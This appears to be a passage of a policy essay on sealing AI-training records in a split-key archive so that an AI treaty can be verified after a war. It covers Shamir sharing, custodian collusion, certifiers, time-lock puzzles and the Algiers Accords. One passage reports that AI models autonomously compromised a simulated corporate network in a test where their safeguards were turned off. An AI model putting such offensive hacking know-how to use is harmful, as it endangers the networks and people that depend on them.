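In 2021, hackers reached data that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used to reunite families separated by war and disaster, and they went unnoticed for seventy days. The data came from at least 60 national societies, and a Swiss storage contractor held it on its systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Data of 515,000 vulnerable people stolen in Red Cross attack*. The attackers entered on 9 November 2021 through an unpatched flaw, and the ICRC announced the breach the following January, according to The Soufan Center (2022).

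The data was encrypted, but the intruders posed as legitimate users, so the system decrypted it for them. The ICRC appealed to them not to share, sell or leak what they had taken. Computer Weekly's *Red Cross cyber attack the work of nation-state actors* reported that the ICRC later concluded the attackers worked for a state, which it did not name. The ICRC took the systems offline and tightened its login checks before bringing them back.

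Refreshing a key share makes stolen copies of the old one useless, but an intruder who is still inside the network can copy the new one. If a custodian had refreshed an online share every week, hackers inside its network for seventy days could have copied all ten new shares as they appeared.

AI has since made such break-ins much cheaper. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as well secured, with no way in planted by its builders. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). In April, the best model had only just managed to take over a small, weakly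 defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI turned off the models' safeguards, had no security staff defending the network, and gave the models a head start through a setup error. A custodian's security team might notice an attack and stop it. But a government at war could run its own model without safeguards and spend far more than a few hundred dollars. Even outside wartime, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

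The archive is at risk because one attacker can now try to break into all seven networks at once. At the median cost in AISI's test, seven attempts would cost less than $1,200. An hourly refresh would not stop an attacker who was inside four networks during the same hour.

Custodians should therefore keep their shares offline, on paper or on a computer that never connects to a network. This makes refresh slower. Networked computers could replace their shares in seconds, but officials handling offline shares in seven countries have to open safes, enter each other's messages safely, and confirm that enough new shares work before they burn the old ones. Carrying the messages on a memory card is risky because the card can also carry malicious software, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges showed.

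An offline refresh might take weeks in a war, so the custodians would probably do it only every few months. A burglar who managed one theft a month would get only three shares between quarterly refreshes. Four burglaries of guarded safes in different countries are much harder than four hacks, so keeping the shares offline is the better choice even though refreshing them is slow.

### Encryption that gets weaker with age

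A thief who steals three shares learns nothing about the key, however powerful the thief's computers are. A stolen copy of the ciphertext is less secure, because the thief can keep it for decades and wait for someone to find a weakness in the cipher. Refreshing the shares doesn't help, because it leaves the key unchanged, and re-encrypting the custodians' copies would not affect the stolen one.

| What an enemy could copy | Usual protection | What could break it |
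|---|---|---|
| Up to three shares | Shamir's method | No computer |
| The 100 TB ciphertext | AES-256, a standard cipher | A flaw in the cipher |
| The public key for threshold decryption | A lattice problem, in newer schemes | A better attack on lattices |
| Messages between custodians | Public-key encryption | A quantum computer, if the method is an older one |

The encryption itself is fairly secure. The best general method for searching keys on a quantum computer would cut the work of breaking AES-256 from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸. At 200 trillion steps a second, this would still take about 50 quadrillion years. The main worry is that someone will find a faster way to break the cipher than searching for the key.

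Older public-key methods, including Diffie-Hellman, would fail against a large quantum computer, so NIST has published replacements. The main ones, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, are secure only if certain problems about lattices with a regular structure are hard to solve. A paper Anthropic released on 30 November 2026, based on work by an internal version of its model Claude, gives a new quantum attack on problems of this kind.

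The attack is far from practical. It would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest settings of the new standards, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack currently needs vastly more computation than older ones. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, thinks the attack matters because, if the standards used larger numbers, their security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether this will make the standards easier to break.

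Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient to use, and no better attacks that run on ordinary computers. CIRG recommends using the highest security level available, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that users can replace a scheme quickly. Replacing a scheme won't protect a ciphertext that an enemy has already copied.

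A joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December reported that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and other companies have joined the NSA in urging a fast move.

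These findings make it harder to promise that any encryption will last for twenty years. They favour the simplest design for the archive, in which the depositor encrypts the records with an ordinary cipher and splits the key with Shamir's method, because this design needs no public key. The depositor could add a second cipher, such as ChaCha20, with a separate key. If the depositor runs AES in a mode that also produces a stream of random-looking bits, it can XOR both streams into the file. An enemy would then have to break both ciphers, and each custodian's share would grow from 32 bytes to 64.

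If the parties need threshold decryption so that custodians can open single checkpoints, they have to accept the risk of using a public key. CIRG's advice to combine schemes applies here, and one of the schemes could use unstructured lattices.

If the depositor sends the original shares to the custodians over the internet, an enemy can record all seven messages, and whoever later breaks the encryption of any four can rebuild the key, so a courier should carry the shares by hand. The threat of later decryption is also a reason to check the shares with Pedersen's method instead of Feldman's.

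The custodians could encrypt refresh messages with one-time pads, which are lists of random numbers that two people share in advance. The sender XORs each message with the next unused number, and the receiver XORs the result with the same number to read it. As with Clipper's split keys, no computer can break the encryption if nobody reuses a number. In Pedersen's version each message is two 32-byte numbers, so ten years of quarterly refreshes would use only about 31 kilobytes of pad for each custodian. The messages would be short enough to type into an offline computer by hand. Custodians would have to keep the pads in a different safe from the share, because a thief who stole both and intercepted the messages could work out the new share after every refresh.

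Some of the contents also become less valuable over time. An enemy that read the archive in 2046 would probably find the models far behind its own, although a list of data centres or a recipe for a dangerous weapon might still be useful. For most of the archive, theft during the war is a bigger danger than a cipher that fails twenty years later.

### Finding out who sold a share

A custodian might also sell its share, or an employee might sell it without the custodian's knowledge. If the buyer keeps the share as a plain number and investigators find it, they can tell which custodian it came from. Sellers could hide their identities by putting several shares into a program that takes the missing shares as input and produces the key without revealing the shares it contains.

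Traceable secret sharing is meant to identify the sellers even then. In 2024, cryptographers Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a practical version that works with Shamir's method. In the small example with a key of 42 and a threshold of three, if custodians 1 and 3 have sold their original shares, 64 and 41, inside such a program, investigators can enter 58 as custodian 5's share, and the program returns 42. They then enter 59, and it returns 6.

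The result has gone up by 61 modulo 97. This is the weight of custodian 5's share when it is combined with the shares of custodians 1 and 3, and no other pair would give it the same weight. With custodians 1 and 2, for example, the result would have gone up by 81. The investigators therefore know that custodians 1 and 3 are the sellers, without having seen their shares. In Boneh, Partap and Rotem's version, each custodian's position on the curve is also a secret random number, so a share is twice as long as the key.

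Tracing works only if investigators can get hold of the program. They plausibly could if criminals offered it for sale, but an enemy intelligence service would keep it, and investigators might find it only if someone defected or the enemy lost the war. Tracing also works only for groups below the threshold. A group that reaches the threshold can rebuild the secret and leak it without leaving anything useful to trace, as *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) notes for a related scheme. In the running example, investigators could trace up to three sellers, but not four who sold the key itself.

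### Four custodians who agree in secret

Any four custodians could open the archive during the war just as they could after it, because Shamir's method works the same way whenever they use it. Copies of their shares would be enough, so the originals could stay in their safes. With threshold decryption, they would not have to meet. The published hashes would still match, the next refresh would go ahead as usual, and the other three custodians would see nothing wrong.

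A time lock on the key wouldn't solve this, because nobody sealing the records can know how long the war will last. The parties could add a lock that only the depositor can open, but then the depositor could keep the archive closed forever.

Penalties are a weak deterrent to opening the archive early because it is so hard to detect. If it was worth $1 billion to a custodian and the chance of getting caught was 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Few governments would agree to be custodians on those terms, and the other parties might not enforce them. In 1944, for example, the Bretton Woods conference recommended closing the Bank for International Settlements, which had been criticized for its dealings with Germany, but the bank still exists.

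Penalties work better on individuals and companies than on governments, which have more power to resist them. A custodian's country could make it a crime to copy a share without permission. That might deter a badly paid archivist, but it would not stop the government from ordering the archivist to copy it.

The parties have more control over who the custodians are. If any four of seven custodians can open the records, 35 groups could do so, few enough to examine one at a time. Each group should include at least one member with a strong reason to refuse to take part in a secret opening, such as an alliance with the depositor or a business that depends on its reputation for discretion. A state organising one has to approach all four members of a group, and any of them can report it. If each had an even chance of doing so, the plan would stay secret only one time in sixteen. Rewards and asylum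 for employees who report an approach would make reports more likely. Once the other custodians hear of an approach, they can refresh their shares without the suspects, provided fewer than four custodians have already handed theirs over.

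## Who decides when the records are opened, and can anyone block it?

Each state at war wants a veto over opening its own records. Without one, four neutral governments could open the archive while the fighting continues, and the enemy could obtain fifty sets of model weights. But a state that broke the limits would also use its veto after the war, and nobody would ever read the evidence. Each state also expects to read its rival's records, so it would like its rival to have no veto. The two states have to agree on the rule in peacetime, before either knows which of them will be accused.

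### Four rules for opening the archive

In the running example, any four of the seven neutral custodians can open the archive. The parties could also require the consent of a belligerent, which would hold a separate part of the key, or forbid any opening before a set date.

| Rule | Who can open the archive | Who can block it | If the depositor's state collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrals only | Any four neutrals | Any four neutrals | Nothing changes |
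| Neutrals plus the depositor | Any four neutrals with the depositor | The depositor alone, or any four neutrals | The archive may stay shut for ever |
| Neutrals plus either belligerent | Any four neutrals with one belligerent | Both belligerents together, or any four neutrals | The other belligerent can still take part |
| Neutrals after a fixed date | Any four neutrals, once the date has passed | Any four neutrals | Nothing changes |

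If only neutral custodians hold the key, a coup or occupation in the depositor's capital doesn't affect whether the records can be opened, because nothing needed to open them is there. But the depositor must then rely entirely on the custodians' honesty and care to prevent an early opening.

Giving the depositor a part of the key protects it much better against early opening. Suppose again that every holder has a 20% chance of losing its part and a 10% chance that an enemy copies it. The risk of early opening falls from 0.27% to 0.03%, but the risk of permanent loss rises from 3.3% to 23%. The 23% figure assumes that the depositor wants the archive opened, but a depositor that cheated can block the opening by destroying its part.

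A new government would inherit the veto and might want to expose its predecessor. For half a century, Soviet leaders kept a sealed packet containing the 1940 order to shoot thousands of Polish prisoners. Boris Yeltsin's government gave Poland a copy of the order in October 1992. But a government installed by the winner of a war might keep the archive shut if the records would disprove the accusations the winner had used to justify the war.

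If either belligerent's consent is enough, the depositor loses its veto and most of its protection. The verifier already has its own part of the key, so during the war it needs only four neutral shares, the same as under the neutrals-only rule. The extra part mainly keeps out third countries, whose chance of opening the archive early falls to 0.05%. The risk of permanent loss is 7.2%. If both belligerents had cheated, they could also agree to suppress the evidence as part of a peace settlement, which would be a problem if other countries had joined the AI treaty and relied on it.

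The rule with a fixed date gives no belligerent a veto, but something has to stop the neutrals from acting before the date.

### Splitting a key in layers

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, worked on rules like these in the 1980s. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) gives the example of a treaty under which some action requires the consent of two members of a Russian team and two of an American one. An ordinary threshold of any four members would let four Americans act alone.

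The solution is to divide the key twice. The key is again 42, and the arithmetic is again modulo 97. The computer first picks a random number, 60, for the American team. The Russian team gets 79, because 60 + 79 = 139, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. The computer then divides each team's number among its members with Shamir's method, using a straight line so that any two members can recover their team's number.

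| Team | Team's number | Line | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 60 | 60 + 5x | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Russian | 79 | 79 + 10x | 89 | 2 | 12 |

The first two members of each team use the weights 2 and −1. The Americans calculate 2 × 65 − 70 = 60. The Russians calculate 2 × 89 − 2 = 176, then subtract 97 to get 79. Three Americans and one Russian would have only the random number 60 and one point on the Russian line, so they could not learn anything about the key.

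For the archive, the seven neutrals can replace the Russian team, with a threshold of four, while the depositor keeps the number 60. If either belligerent's consent should be enough, each belligerent gets a copy of 60. The neutrals can refresh their shares as before, since refreshing them leaves 79 unchanged.

*Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) describes an alliance in which the United States keeps a veto but two of its three allies must also agree. The depositor's veto works the same way. This is one of twenty possible rules for four participants, ignoring differences in who plays which part. Simmons credits the cryptographers Ito, Saito and Nishizeki with proving that key splitting can enforce any such rule, as long as a group that can open the secret can still do so when more people join it. Their method divides the key separately for each permitted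 group, which soon becomes unwieldy. Requiring the depositor plus any four neutrals would take 35 divisions, whereas the layered method needs one.

The condition in that proof means that no way of splitting the key can enforce a compromise a depositor might accept, in which the neutrals can open the archive unless the depositor objects within thirty days. Four neutrals who can open the archive can still do so after the depositor objects, so the depositor would have to rely on their promise to respect the objection.

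### Shares that need a further message

Another way to prevent four neutrals from opening the archive secretly, besides adding a belligerent's part, is to withhold a number they need to open it. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* discusses a missile battery with a dozen officers. In normal times, even all twelve acting together should be unable to launch a missile. In a crisis, the commander wants to be able to let any two of them launch, because an enemy might destroy headquarters before it could send the launch codes. Simmons proposes handing out the shares in peacetime, when couriers can travel safely, and sending one short number when the crisis comes. Until that number arrives, the officers have no better chance of finding the code than an outsider who guesses.

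The number 60 could play this role in the archive. The parties would give it to a certifier, a body that decides whether the condition for opening is met. Until the certifier releases the number, the seven custodians can't open the archive even together, and the certifier can't open it alone.

A single certifier could block the opening forever by refusing to release its number or by losing it. The parties could instead divide the number among five certifiers, any two of whom could release it. With the same invented odds, the risk of early opening would fall from 0.27% to 0.02%, and the risk of permanent loss would rise only from 3.3% to 4.0%. The certifiers would have to be independent of the custodians, because the same governments under another name would add little protection.

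Simmons also wanted the commander to be able to withdraw permission when a crisis passed. In that design, the missile changes its launch code so that the old message stops working. Nobody can change the key of every copy of an archive, but the certifiers could replace their number, 60, with another, such as 70. They would then send the custodians adjustments that lower the neutrals' combined number from 79 to 69, without revealing the amount to any single custodian. The total is still 139, and the old 60 becomes useless if at least four custodians erase their old shares. The parties could then withdraw permission if a ceasefire collapsed after the message had gone out but before the custodians met.

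### Choosing the event

| Trigger | Who could certify it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | The mediator | Fighting resumes |
| Peace treaty | The country that keeps the signed original | The belligerents never sign one |
| Court ruling | The court | A belligerent rejects its jurisdiction |
| UN Security Council vote | The UN secretariat | The United States or China vetoes it |
| Date | Anyone | The war is still going on |

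A peace treaty is the clearest sign that a war is over, but it can take a very long time to arrive. The Korean War ended with an armistice in 1953 and still has no peace treaty. Requiring a Security Council vote would give both likely belligerents the veto that the parties were trying to avoid, and each could use it to keep the other side's records sealed as well as its own.

A ceasefire usually comes sooner but may settle little, as the American war with Iran shows. The two countries announced a ceasefire on 7 April 2026 and signed a fourteen-point memorandum on 17 June. On 8 July, after new American strikes, President Trump declared the deal "over", according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). But a week later neither government had formally declared the memorandum void, and each accused the other of violating it first, as Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum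 of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported.

The memorandum allowed sixty days to negotiate a final deal. Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reports that this period ended in August. Yet Iran still wanted the memorandum to be the basis for further talks in October, according to *Reparations by Another Name* (Naaman, 2026), which describes the memorandum as having formally ended military operations.

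Custodians told to open an archive at the first ceasefire would have opened it in April, three months before the heavy strikes of July. If they had been told to wait for ninety days of ceasefire, ignoring minor exchanges of fire, they would have opened it on 6 July, two days before Trump said the deal was over. Requiring a full year without attacks would be safer, but a state that had deposited records could then keep its archive shut by firing one missile every eleven months. To prevent this, the certifiers would need permission to disregard attacks by that state.

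Someone other than the belligerents should certify that the war has ended. In 2026, Trump at one point claimed the two sides had reached a settlement, while Tehran said there was no "final conclusion" yet, according to CBS News' *Iran Updates*.

### The Algiers Accords

Iran and the United States had once before successfully relied on an outsider to certify that a condition had been met. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans. Iran wanted its money before it released them, and the United States wanted them freed before it returned the money.

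Algeria acted as go-between for the United States and Iran. The Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis* recounts that Algerian officials worked separately with each side, and that each side signed separately. When the talks stalled over the value of the frozen assets, according to the NESA Center's *40 Years Later*, the Algerians proposed that Algeria itself issue a declaration listing what each side would do, so that neither government had to sign a treaty with the other.

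The declaration by the Government of Algeria (1981) set out how Iran's assets would be released. The United States would move Iranian gold and money into an escrow account in the name of Algeria's central bank, held at a central bank acceptable to both sides. Once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran safely, its central bank would order the release of the assets. Until then, either side could withdraw with 72 hours' notice. If Iran gave notice, the assets would go back to the United States. If the United States gave notice, the release would still go ahead if the hostages left within the 72 hours. Otherwise, the assets would go back to the United States.

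Iran and the United States chose the Bank of England to hold the assets. On 20 January 1981, the assets reached the bank, the hostages flew out, and the bank carried out Algeria's instructions, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986). It sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans that banks had made to Iran.

Several features of this arrangement would suit an archive. The assets were held outside both countries, so neither could take them back by changing its laws. Algeria decided whether the condition had been met, while a bank in another country held the assets, much as certifiers and custodians would divide the work. The declaration also specified in advance where the assets would go in each case, which left little to dispute when the time came.

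The condition in 1981 was unusually easy to check because Algerian officials only had to count 52 people, whereas deciding if a war has ended takes judgement. Both sides also gained something at the same moment, but a depositor handing over its records would get nothing at that moment. The parties could partly recreate this exchange by opening two archives together, so that each side can read the other's records only when its own are open too. Algeria could have sent the money back if the exchange had failed. An enemy that has read a set of model weights can't give the knowledge back, so the custodians need to be surer than Algeria was that the condition has been met.

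The Algiers Accords also included a much slower release. Half of the money from banks in the United States went into a security account until it held $1 billion, to pay American claims against Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran would get the remainder only when the president of a new arbitration tribunal certified that every award against it had been paid. According to the Dutch treaty text in the Tractatenblad (1981), the account's "sole purpose" was to secure and pay the tribunal's awards. The tribunal was still working more than forty years later.

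Even the fast part led to a dispute, because the loans cost less to repay than expected. By March 1986 the leftover money and interest in New York had reached $485 million. Iran wanted it back, and the United States argued that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had no power to decide the matter. The tribunal heard the case under a clause in the declaration that let either side take disputes about the declaration to binding arbitration. It ruled that the United States could not keep money that was not needed for the agreed purposes. The drafters of an archive treaty will also overlook something, so the treaty would need a similar clause.

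### Locks that open on a date

If the records open on a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether the war is over. Custodians could promise to wait until then, but they could secretly break that promise, so cryptographers have looked for ways to build the delay into the encryption.

In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the time-lock puzzle. The solver squares a number again and again, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. With the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77, ten squarings of 2 give:

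2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The depositor can take a shortcut because they know the primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The depositor can reduce that exponent modulo 6 × 10 = 60, which turns 1,024 into 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and trillions of squarings, the depositor could find the answer in moments and use it to encrypt the archive's key, while everyone else would need years to find it.

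How long a time-lock puzzle will take to solve is hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest published one meant to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor, and a team with specialised hardware needed about two months. A large quantum computer could find the puzzle's secret primes and skip the repeated squaring that is meant to take years.

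An enemy with a copy of the puzzle can also start work on the day of sealing. To prevent this, *Encapsulated Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) divides the puzzle among several trustees, so nobody can begin until enough of them combine their pieces. The trustees can check at the start that the puzzle contains the right key and takes no more work than claimed. Bellare and Goldwasser wanted to protect citizens from a future government that might abuse an escrow system. Under their scheme, such a government could unlock a few people's messages with effort, but not everyone's at once.

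A time-lock puzzle would put a delay of, say, six months between the custodians' decision to open the archive and the first reading. A depositor that heard about an improper opening could use the time to protest and to move equipment that the records would expose. But the depositor couldn't stop the puzzle from being solved, because anyone with a copy of the assembled puzzle could finish it.

The drand network allows a more precise opening time. Its members, which include companies and universities, jointly publish a new random value every few seconds, along with a threshold signature that no small group of them can produce alone. A depositor can encrypt a key so that the signature for a chosen future moment unlocks it. This makes the members another set of custodians, chosen by somebody else. Enough of them acting together could produce the signature early, and if the network shut down before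 the date, nobody could produce it at all. A large quantum computer could also break the mathematics behind the signatures.

If the war is still going on when the date arrives, human custodians could postpone the opening, but drand or a puzzle already in circulation would not allow a delay.

A date may be more useful for ending a veto. The depositor could hold the number 60 and place a copy of it under a twenty-year lock. The neutrals would need the depositor's consent to open the archive during those twenty years, but could open it without consent afterwards. A depositor that had cheated could delay the reading for twenty years, and by then its models would probably be obsolete.

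### Opening only part of the archive

The veto matters less if each opening reveals only part of the records. With threshold decryption, custodians can open a single file and leave the rest sealed. Simmons did something similar with prepositioned shares. Different activating messages can unlock different secrets from the same shares, so a commander could release one missile while keeping control of the others. Certifiers could first release the number that unlocks the chip-use logs, and release the number for a particular checkpoint only if the logs looked suspicious.

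The verifier could also learn the result of a check without seeing any file. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, outlines how this might work in the neutral data centre that he and his colleagues proposed. Computers at the depositor's site first produce commitments to the work they do. The neutral data centre later uses these to confirm that it has received the true data, runs the agreed tests, and releases only the results. Both sides can inspect every byte of the test program, an advantage over using a human visitor, whose memory nobody can inspect. The verifier's tests can also stay secret, which keeps a depositor from preparing for them and protects any dangerous knowledge they contain.

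For the sealed archive, four custodians would bring their shares to the data centre, which would rerun the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and report only whether it matched. The depositor could not stop this by withholding its data. Yes-or-no answers for all 49 gaps between 50 checkpoints would reveal at most 49 bits, compared with 16 trillion bits in one set of weights. Even one bit can be sensitive, such as whether any training took place at a certain site, so the two sides should agree on the questions before the records are sealed.

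Rerunning training takes a lot of computing. If the original run took 100 days on 100,000 chips, each of the 49 gaps covers about two days, and a neutral data centre with 1,000 similar chips would need around 200 days to repeat one. If the archive included some full checkpoints saved an hour apart, at moments the verifier picked, the data centre could repeat one of those hours in about four days.

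Some of the technology exists. OpenMined, a non-profit, has run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which code that all the parties had inspected ran on private data from more than one of them. It used confidential computing, which relies on chips that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Harack considers this technology good enough for commercial models but warns that its makers did not design it to resist great powers, and expects a more robust system to take a few years of research. Until then, a depositor could reasonably worry that the enemy might extract the depositor's model weights from the neutral data centre.

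### What refusals and missing shares prove

One missing share is almost no evidence of deliberate blocking, because if each of the seven custodians independently has a 20% chance of losing its share, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. Four or more missing shares are more suspicious, since this would happen by accident only 3.3% of the time, and the verifier should look at who lost them. If exactly four are missing and all four holders depended on the depositor, chance alone would pick that group about 3% of the time, because there are 35 possible groups of four. But a war can easily destroy the shares of four neighbouring countries together, so the verifier would also need to know what had happened to the buildings that held them.

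A false share is harder to explain than a missing one. The published check values would expose it. Without them, six custodians could still recover the key if one of their shares was false, using a method by McEliece and Sarwate that Simmons describes. They could then tell who had supplied the false share because it would not lie on the recovered curve. That custodian might be dishonest or might have acted under threat, but neither would show that the depositor cheated.

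Courts have been cautious about refusals to produce records. After two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, Britain refused to show the International Court of Justice its naval orders, saying they were secret. The court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events supported. If the parties to an AI treaty want a refusal to count as a violation, they should write that into the treaty.

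A refusal to open the records is stronger evidence of cheating if honest depositors rarely refuse. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the depositor cheated, and that a cheating depositor would refuse 90% of the time. An honest depositor might refuse a full opening 30% of the time, for fear of exposing its data centres to attack. A refusal would then raise the probability of cheating to only 43%, which is a poor basis for sanctions. If the verifier asked instead for a check in a neutral data centre that revealed only a yes or no, an honest depositor might refuse just 5% of the time. If a cheating depositor were still 90% likely to refuse, a refusal would raise the probability of cheating to 82%.
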